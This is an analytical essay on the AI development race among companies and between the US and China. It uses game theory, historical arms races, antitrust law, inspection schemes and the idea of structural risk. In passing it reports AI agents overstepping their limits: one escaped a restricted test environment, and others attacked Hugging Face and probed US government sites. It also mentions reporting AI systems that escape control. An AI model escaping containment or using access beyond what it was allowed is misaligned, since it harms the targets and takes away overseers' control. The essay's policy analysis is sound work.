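Companies probably give up the least by agreeing to testing. In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, whether or not other companies did the same. Altman soon said OpenAI would match this (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Later that month, six companies signed the voluntary accord with Trump, which covers audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety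 Accord*). A company willing to test its models whatever its rivals do is in something like a harmony game, at least on testing. The accord did little about speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its message as press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

Delaying a release loses a company sales. If its best model normally stays ahead of rivals for three months, a six-week delay takes away almost half of that lead. Customers may also doubt that they are buying from the future leader. Hornstein reported such worries in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, after the two companies promised to slow down. But a delayed release doesn't have to slow research, because the company can keep using the model internally, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

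Delaying training can also delay every later model. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after an AI agent got out of its restricted test environment, and later wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI was arguing for shared rules at the time, so it had a motive to stress the cost. The pause was also short, ending on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

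Some restraint benefits the company that practices it. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a race to the top. It gives a company some reward for acting alone, which raises S. The evidence is Amodei's account of his own company, though, and a rival can copy a popular safety practice without slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objects that Anthropic pulls others along in the race to superintelligence as well as the race to the top, since it is building superintelligence as fast as it sets examples.

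杜 suspects that the companies' real motive for slowing down is to save money. Each new generation of models costs more and improves less, and a company about to sell shares would rather explain slower growth as responsibility. If this is right, the companies give up less by slowing down than they imply, and the case that they face a dilemma is weaker. It also makes restraint a poor sign of good intentions, because rivals can't tell whether a company that slows down to save money would still slow down if that meant losing money.

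### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on making models more capable, and many of them now work on alignment.

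As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build better ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who gives the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the model behind it slightly underestimates this effect. The group expects the waiting periods to have a larger effect if companies observe them for as long as AI is taking over AI research.

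| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| **60 to 90 days** | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better methods in the meantime and use them once training begins. The run will start six weeks late, but the model may well be better than it would have been. A waiting period has more effect because it keeps researchers from using the newest model in their work, and the lost time adds up over successive models.

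Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because a company can lose six weeks of sales from its next model but only a few days of research progress. In that case the delay shows that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety, but not that it will give up much of its position in the race. Some critics wanted Anthropic to slow down far more. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic has slowed from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when it needs to stop. If there are six more generations of models, which he considers an optimistic assumption, 14-day waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

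The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked something else in the announcement, but the rise doesn't fit the idea that a company that slows down on its own will fail.

OpenAI responded the same day. Altman and Brockman proposed that all the leading companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and that a company should have to show it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI had stopped training twice earlier in the year, but both times after something had gone wrong. The first time was in the summer, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Heath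 (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI was also moving resources to safety at the time. OpenAI said after the second pause that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

By early December it was too soon to know whether Anthropic would lose anything by the delay. Its next model can't be compared with its rivals' until it comes out, and even then the effect of the delay will be hard to separate from everything else. We also can't infer from a six-week delay how a company would fare if it stopped for a year. But Anthropic chose to wait without any promise that others would, which refutes the strongest version of the companies' complaint, that competition leaves them no room to slow down at all.

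### What the law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay better models closely resembles one. A good motive may not protect the companies involved. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against it and rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

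A company can slow down on its own without breaking this law, even after seeing a rival slow down, because similar behaviour isn't illegal without an agreement. But it is difficult to prove that there was no agreement. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

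Even if the subscribers lose, such suits can discourage the statements that would help in a stag hunt. A company that says "we will slow down if you do" reassures its rivals, but a plaintiff could quote the statement against it. Legal risk can also turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier stag hunt, joint restraint was worth 4, racing alone 3 and a joint race 2. If slowing down together exposed each company to legal costs of 1.5, joint restraint would be worth only 2.5, less than racing alone.

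Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver, but Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, because companies can test their models and share safety research without agreeing on speed, but would probably need a waiver to agree on a date before which nobody will train a larger model. An American waiver would still leave European competition law in place, and Constantin notes that the companies have nobody in Europe to ask for an equivalent.

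Legislation avoids the antitrust problem because a company that obeys a limit Congress sets on the pace of AI development hasn't made a deal with its competitors. American law also generally protects companies that lobby together for such a limit. In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law and describes everything Anthropic has done so far as voluntary and unilateral.

Antitrust law is also a convenient excuse for a company that would rather race. One test of a company's sincerity is whether it takes the steps it can legally take alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken some of these steps, though mostly ones that required little sacrifice.

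### A true dilemma, or a stag hunt held in place by doubt?

The companies could be in a true prisoner's dilemma or in something worse, depending partly on whose aims count. Suppose a company answers only to its shareholders. Winning the race would triple its value (W = 2), and either losing or a catastrophe would wipe it out (L = D = −1), since shareholders can't lose more than they invested. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 1.7, a joint race 0.35, joint restraint 0 and restraint alone −1. This is a deadlock, so the shareholders would reject an agreement to stop even if everyone was sure to keep it. These payoffs leave out most of the harm from a catastrophe, which would fall on other people.

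Company leaders say they count that harm. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. These statements fit both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, because they don't show whether a company would hold back if it knew that all its rivals had and that it could have the whole market to itself by going ahead.

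Joint restraint among American companies may also be worth less than it seems, because Chinese developers could keep going. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If Lifland is right, a pact among American companies would not give them enough time to do that, and each would have less reason to prefer it to racing.

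The case for a stag hunt is that so many people in the race say they want restraint. In July 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies joined the earlier calls for it, according to Constantin. In August Siegler thought that the companies seemed to be holding back together without a formal agreement, like racing drivers under a yellow flag (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). This is what a stag hunt would look like if trust were growing. But it didn't last, and three weeks later Siddiqui described "rapid rollouts across the industry" in an article about Altman's hope of a joint pause (*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). OpenAI was also short of computing power, so some of its caution may have come from necessity.

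Doubt is a bigger obstacle for several companies than for two countries. In the earlier stag hunt, the tipping point was a one-third chance that the rival would race. Suppose that a company with those payoffs has four rivals, that each has an independent 10% chance of racing, and that a single racer is enough to spoil the joint restraint. The chance that at least one of them races is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

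which is just over one third, so the company races. It would have held back against any one of these rivals, and all five may want the same thing.

Companies also have a reason to doubt each other that countries lack. 杜 observes that investors will see a slowdown by one company as a sign that it can't keep up, but a slowdown by three as an industry decision. A company might therefore hide its willingness to stop until others have declared theirs. The September calls for a slowdown solved that part of the problem for Altman, Amodei and Musk. But 杜 expects Google and Meta to carry on, because they are behind and have large profits from other businesses.

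The companies may have different payoffs. Anthropic's leaders might prefer joint restraint to winning, while another company's leaders might prefer to win. One such company would be enough to keep everyone racing, because the others would expect it to continue whatever they did. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* also warns that it will be difficult to get every frontier developer to agree. So the doubt that keeps cautious companies racing may be partly justified, and reassuring each other won't be enough if a rival really does want to win.

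## Would accurate information end the race?

The United States has twice discovered during an arms race that its rival was far behind, and both times it kept building, even though correcting a mistake about a rival should stop a race based on that mistake.

### The German bomb

American scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. But by 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and the German project stayed small. The Allies did not know this, so they sent a team of soldiers and scientists, the Alsos mission, into Europe behind their advancing armies to look for German laboratories. In November 1944, the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

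Eight months later, after Germany had surrendered, the Manhattan Project tested its bomb. One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, had already left the project after hearing that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt in 1939 about a possible German bomb, later said he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use this remark to show how much uncertainty about Germany drove the American effort.

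That was true of Einstein and Rotblat, but by 1944 the US government had other reasons to continue. It was still fighting Japan, and it had already spent much of the project's $2 billion. Rotblat also recalled hearing the project's director, General Leslie Groves, say in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Officials who thought like Groves preferred being the only ones with a bomb to a world without one, so news about Germany could not change their choice.

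The Germans were wrong about the race too. Ten of their leading nuclear scientists were prisoners in an English country house when they heard about Hiroshima, and some at first refused to believe it because they thought they were ahead. They had never raced very hard, partly because they didn't think anyone could build a bomb during the war.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". In August 1960 an American spy satellite sent back its first film, which showed more Soviet territory than all earlier spy flights combined. Settling the question took another year of pictures.

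| American intelligence estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| **August 1958** | 100 in 1960, 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| **June 1961** | 50 to 100 |
| **September 1961** | 10 to 25 |
| **Actual number in 1961** | 4 |

The United States had 40 missiles in 1961, when it learned that it was not behind the Soviet Union, and over 1,000 by 1965. It therefore built about 96% of the 1965 total after learning this. These figures come from Emery-Xu and colleagues, who nonetheless blame the build-up on the belief that the country was behind.

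Some of the later missiles were already on order, and the Air Force, which wanted many more, might have got them if not for the satellite pictures. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense at the time, gave another explanation in 1967. The pictures had corrected Washington's error about how many missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961. It had few, but it had the factories to make a great many, and nobody in Washington could tell from the pictures whether it planned to. McNamara said the United States would have built fewer missiles if it had known more about Soviet plans.

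The Soviet Union did not give up either when the truth came out. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy said in a speech that the United States was well ahead, and Khrushchev then knew his bluff had failed. The next year Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for the long-range ones he lacked. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had as many intercontinental missiles as the United States.

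### When the rival was further along

A government that always assumed its fears were exaggerated would have been right about Germany in 1944 and Soviet missiles in 1961, but badly wrong about the Soviet atomic bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. The first Soviet test came on 29 August. A CIA report repeated the 1953 estimate on 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the test. Accurate information made this race faster, since Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb four months after the announcement.

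It would have been wrong about Soviet biological weapons for even longer. The United States ended its programme in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed the treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, some of them in closed cities that most maps left out. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

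Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that he had believed the United States was hiding one too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited American sites and found no such programme. Soviet scientists had therefore spent two decades racing against an American programme that did not exist. American officials, meanwhile, had underestimated the Soviet programme.

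These four cases are famous because the errors were very large, so we can't infer from them how often governments overestimate a rival. But they show that a rival's own statements are a poor guide to its weapons, since the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force and hid its biological weapons program.

### When knowing more raises the danger

In 1944 and 1961 the good news was that the rival was far behind. Bad news about a rival's progress can make a race more reckless, as it did in 1949, and one well-known model suggests that teams may be safest when they know nothing at all. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability x, which can fall anywhere between 0 and μ with equal likelihood. Each also chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions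 slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest

score = x − s

The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, and suppose first that neither knows anyone's capability, even its own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/2. But it also adds a disaster risk of ε to the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. These effects cancel, so neither team has a reason to reduce its safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

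When each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team will probably lose if it is careful, so it gives up safety for a better chance of winning. Each team's best choice is a safety level equal to half its capability (s = x/2). A team with capability 1.5 chooses 0.75, and one with capability 0.4 chooses 0.2. The stronger team still wins, and the average risk of disaster is one third.

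If both teams' capabilities are public, the risk of disaster depends on the gap between them. Suppose they are 1.5 and 1.4. The weaker team gains nothing by losing safely, so it will drop all its precautions if that lets it win, which gives it a score of 1.4. To stay ahead, the stronger team can have a safety level of at most 0.1, so the risk is 90%. If it hadn't known its rival's capability, it would have chosen 0.75 and the risk would have been 25%. But if the weaker team's capability is only 0.3, the stronger team can be completely safe and still win, so public knowledge lowers the risk from 25% to zero. Over all possible pairs, the added risk in close races outweighs the reduction in uneven ones, and the average risk is 42%.

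Other settings give different results.

| Two teams | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e = 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **e = 1, μ = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **e = 0.5, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger rises as teams know more, but their formulas don't always support this. In the last row, where the teams are less hostile, the risk is lower when each team knows both capabilities than when it knows only its own. Secrecy also reduces the risk only slightly when there are many teams. With five teams and the settings in the first row, the risk is 60% if teams know no capabilities, and 67% whether they know only their own or everyone's.

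The finding that complete ignorance is safest also seems hard to use. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were close to complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A company that has just trained the best model in the world knows more than those developers did.

### How much luck matters

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues change this by giving luck a role. In their version, with two states,

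chance of winning = σ(m × lead in score)

where σ is the same rising curve that CAISI uses for test tasks, and m measures how decisive a lead is. With m = 2, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins 55% of the time. With m = 50 it wins 99% of the time, which is close to the original model.

Both papers find that complete ignorance is at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability. They differ on whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capability too. Armstrong and colleagues find that at maximum enmity, public knowledge is never safer than private knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only if a small lead is very likely to decide the race. In their main example, with high enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. When luck matters that much, a state gains little by cutting corners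 on safety, even against a rival it knows to be close.

A race may become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments could see how to build a bomb, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think this is why they began to put speed before safety. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities could make the race safer while nobody knows which methods will lead to superintelligence, but more dangerous once those methods are widely known.

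Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. Each state then controls less of the total risk, so it has less reason to be careful, and the race becomes more dangerous. Under the same assumption, a country in the earlier payoff model could decide to stay out altogether. The results differ because states in the Emery-Xu model have to race and can choose only how carefully they do it.

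Their historical examples are less convincing than the mathematics. They pick one case for each combination of gap size (large or small) and knowledge (public or private), and all four fit the theory. South Africa, for instance, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. But other factors could explain these outcomes, and the missile race continued after the gap became public, when it should have eased according to the theory.

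### Position, aims and danger

Both models are about information on a rival's position. They assume that each side already knows how dangerous it is to cut corners and how much its rival's victory would hurt it. In an AI race, a government might lack any of these three kinds of information, and each has a different effect.

News about who is ahead can make each side race harder or ease off. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that the effect depends on how hostile the two sides are. A moderately hostile state that is behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up, but between bitter enemies a larger gap makes the race more dangerous. So if the United States proved to China that it was a year ahead, China might relax or take more risks, depending on what it thought an American victory would mean.

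Information about a rival's aims matters only in a stag hunt, and only if it moves our estimate past the tipping point. In the earlier example with a 20% risk of catastrophe, the tipping point was 56%. An American official who thought there was a 70% chance that China would race, and then learned that the chance was 40%, should therefore stop racing.

Evidence about the shared danger can change the game itself. Unlike evidence that the rival is peaceful, it can also affect both sides at once. But it has to convince both, or the pessimist will race because the optimist does, as in the earlier example.

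A government that warns its rival about the danger also has a credibility problem, because it would benefit if the rival slowed down. Washington and Beijing could each reasonably distrust a warning from the other. Test results that the rival can reproduce with its own models are more persuasive than reports it has to take on trust.

Accurate information about the danger could also encourage racing if it is reassuring. The fear that an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere led the physicist Edward Teller to privately urge a delay for more calculations. The Manhattan Project's scientists then showed that ignition was very unlikely, which removed one of the few arguments for waiting. If the true risk from superintelligence is 2%, a pessimist that learns this will face a prisoner's dilemma.

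### Why each side must know that the other knows

Suppose both governments learn that the danger is high enough to make the race a stag hunt. If Washington doesn't know that Beijing has seen the evidence, it may still expect Beijing to race, and so race itself. Beijing may do the same if it doesn't know that Washington has seen the evidence. They need common knowledge, which means that both know a fact, both know that the other knows it, both know that the other knows that they know it, and so on.

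Passing messages back and forth doesn't produce common knowledge. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with a puzzle called the electronic mail game, which we can adapt to AI. Suppose American scientists are about to finish a study that has an even chance of showing a serious danger. If it doesn't show one, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and Washington races. If it does, the game is the earlier stag hunt, in which a side races if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the other will. In that case, Washington sends Beijing a message. Beijing's system automatically confirms it, Washington's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a one-in-ten chance of being lost.

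If Beijing hears nothing, there is a 91% chance that the study found no danger, so Beijing races. Now suppose that Washington has sent its message but received no confirmation. Either the message or the reply got lost. The chance that it was the message is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 53%

in which case Beijing has heard nothing and will race. Since 53% is more than one third, Washington races too. Next, suppose that Beijing received the message and confirmed it, but heard nothing more. There is a 53% chance that its confirmation got lost, and we have just seen that Washington would then race. So Beijing races as well. The same reasoning applies after the tenth message or the hundredth. Both sides can know about the danger, and know that the other knows, and still race.

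Rubinstein doubted that real people would behave like this after many messages had got through. The result also depends on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's version of the stag hunt, a country holds back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89% likely to race. With those payoffs, Washington could hold back even after getting no reply, because 53% is below that threshold.

Governments can avoid the problem by learning something together. If two leaders announce side by side that they have both seen the same test results, neither has to wonder whether the other knows about them. A joint experiment by scientists from both countries would work even better. But *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that generals, intelligence analysts, scientists and politicians within one government can understand the same uncertainty differently. Two presidents could therefore reach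 an understanding that their armed forces did not share.

### How good inspections need to be

A government can announce that it has stopped racing and then secretly continue, so its rival will want to check. Armies and scientists have proposed checks ranging from satellite pictures of data centres to special chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips could occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Inspectors could compare these records with the developer's account of its training to find out whether the developer had broken the rules.

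How reliable inspections need to be depends on the risk of catastrophe. In the earlier model, winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9. Suppose that a country caught cheating loses its head start and ends up in an even race. At a 2% risk of catastrophe, cheating is worth 0.8 if undetected and −0.18 if detected, so inspectors need at least an 82% chance of catching a cheat to deter it. At an 8% risk, they need only a 22% chance. Above 10%, a country that understands the danger wouldn't want to cheat even without inspections. Inspections can therefore be less reliable if both sides are convinced of the danger.

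Inspections would still be useful for reassurance. At an 11% risk, a country holds back only if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is below about 10%. If an official initially puts the chance of a secret Chinese project at 30%, a clean inspection would lower that estimate to 10% only if inspectors had about a 74% chance of finding such a project if it existed.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy, and that verification has worked in the past under these two conditions. It is doubtful that the conditions would hold here, because the companies that say they are building superintelligence also sell their models to millions of customers and use the same kinds of chips for both activities. Inspectors could easily find a large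 data centre, but they would have trouble telling what it was for.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose a deal in which the weaker side agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Most countries accepted a similar bargain over nuclear weapons. The leader can stop sharing if the weaker side cheats, which can give the weaker side enough reason to comply without outside enforcement. But when being first brings great rewards, the deal works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too wide nor too narrow. It would also require the United States to share AI technology with China while it is restricting what China can buy.

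### Testing each other's models

American and British government testers already examine Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. These tests mostly show where China stands in the race. They can calm a government that has just read that China has caught up, but they could also alarm it if the next Chinese model matches the best American ones.

China is less able to do the same. Its companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed and don't offer them in China. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists Chinese access to American models among the questions that official talks need to settle. Until that question is settled, Beijing will have to judge American progress partly from the claims of American companies and officials, who often have reasons to exaggerate.

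If the US and Chinese governments each tested their own models for dangerous behaviour by the same methods and compared the results, both would learn about the shared danger. They could do this without revealing exactly how capable their models were. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

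### The talks in 2026

The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings calls a mismatch. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that more than two years went by without another round. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start again. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued talks would also show Washington how far China had got and where it was vulnerable. That gives Washington a good reason to attend, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say very little.

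Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China and the US held their first new session in September, as part of their trade negotiations. During Xi's visit to Washington that month, they agreed to hold another by the end of November and to set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards, while Trump said he was reluctant to add them because he wanted to keep the American lead.

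The two governments even use different names for their talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House statement about a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a Chinese one about an "AI Dialogue". The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so this may not reflect a real disagreement. But the wording makes it harder to know whether the two governments have discussed superintelligence in the usual sense, and common knowledge requires them to be sure they mean the same thing.

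When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent saying this has "nothing to do with competition". Bessent is right, because the agreement restricts how armies use AI but leaves both countries free to build it as fast as they like. He also said that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the US government had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

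The incident channel could do more to slow the race than the military agreement, because reports of AI systems escaping control would give both governments evidence of the shared danger. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the channel as a way to report incidents that threaten national security, and names mistrust as one obstacle. Reporting an accident is embarrassing and can reveal how advanced the AI was. The Soviet government had a hotline to Washington in 1979, but it still falsely blamed the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat. The two governments are more likely to report incidents that cross borders, such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers, because the other side would probably find out anyway.

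## Does a race driven by beliefs count as structural risk?

If the AI race is a true prisoner's dilemma, well-informed and decent leaders would race too, so there is little point in looking for someone to blame. If leaders race because they have the facts wrong, somebody made a mistake, and somebody else may have encouraged it. Exposing one person's mistake or lie may be enough to stop it doing more harm. But if the cause is structural, correcting or replacing one person achieves little, and governments have to change everyone's situation at once.

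### The idea of structural risk

In 2019, most writers on the dangers of AI divided them into misuse by malicious people and accidents in which a system did something unintended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this left out the harm a technology can do by changing the situation people are in. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one view, which historians still debate, this helped to bring about the war and make it so large, even though nobody misused the trains and they ran as intended.

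When people classify a harm as misuse or an accident, they focus on one agent, such as a criminal or a careless engineer, who could have prevented it by acting differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many situations the risk would be about the same even if one agent changed their behavior. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

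An accident that seems ordinary can also have structural causes. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would compare badly with competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

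The idea of structural risk included beliefs from the start. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether a technology leads to more misunderstanding, and whether it makes competition "appear to be more of a winner-take-all situation". A government that overestimates the prize is under the same pressure as one that faces a large prize. In their main example of AI's effects, states that feared AI had made their nuclear forces easy to find might escalate early in a crisis, whether or not the fear was correct.

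Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, explicitly includes beliefs, warning that nuclear deterrence could collapse if a country had the "ability (or suspected ability)" to destroy an enemy's arsenal. Kilian names trust, power and incentives as the three forces behind structural risk, so distrust between two governments counts as a structural cause even if it is unjustified. But the definition is very broad, covering social pressures that make AI dangerous, AI systems that disrupt society, and feedback loops between the two. Kilian thinks most AI risks have structural underpinnings, so calling a particular race a structural risk adds little to our understanding of it.

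Sam Clarke, an AI governance researcher, accepts this breadth but concludes from it that structure is a way of looking at any risk rather than a category of risks (*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 post written with Jess Whittlestone). On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but we can ask how much incentives contributed to a given harm. The relevant incentives are those that push even competent, well-intentioned people towards harmful choices.

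In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Dafoe co-wrote, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) define structural risks more narrowly, as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems and that changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented. They also write in a summary that "no single agent is at fault", which is a separate condition. For example, a looter in a riot is at fault, but the shop would have lost its stock without him.

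### Blame

The machine learning researcher David Krueger thinks the large majority of the existential risk from AI is structural, as with climate change. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he objects that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but he thinks most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

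Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that the words work the other way round. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful. Another commenter objected to any wording that leaves nobody responsible, writing that "Moloch is made of people". (Moloch is a nickname in these circles for destructive competition that nobody controls.)

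A comment under Clarke's post lists the finer distinctions that lawyers make. Someone who causes harm may have intended it, known it would follow, known that it might follow (recklessness), failed to know this when they should have (negligence), or had no way of knowing (accident). In the earlier example, the optimistic government put the risk of catastrophe at 2% when it was 20%. A catastrophe would be an accident if 2% was the best reading of the evidence, but negligence if the government had never asked its own scientists. The pessimistic government knew that the risk was 20% and raced anyway, which looks like recklessness.

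But the pessimist knew that the optimist would race, and it made its best available choice given that. So the actor who is most blameworthy on the lawyers' scale can also have the clearest structural excuse.

### A strict version

None of these definitions mentions equilibria, but we can build a strict definition from them. Under it, a race is a structural risk if it is an equilibrium, it is Pareto-inferior to another available outcome, and none of the racers acts out of malice. The equilibrium condition explains why nobody stops alone, and the Pareto condition rules out conflicts in which somebody gets what they want.

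| Actual game | Is a joint race an equilibrium? | Would both sides prefer joint restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Yes | Yes |
| **Stag hunt** | Yes | Yes |
| **Deadlock** | Yes | No |
| **Harmony** | No | Yes |

Only the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt meet both conditions. (The test ignores bystanders. Two governments in deadlock could endanger every other country, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe would probably still call that structural.)

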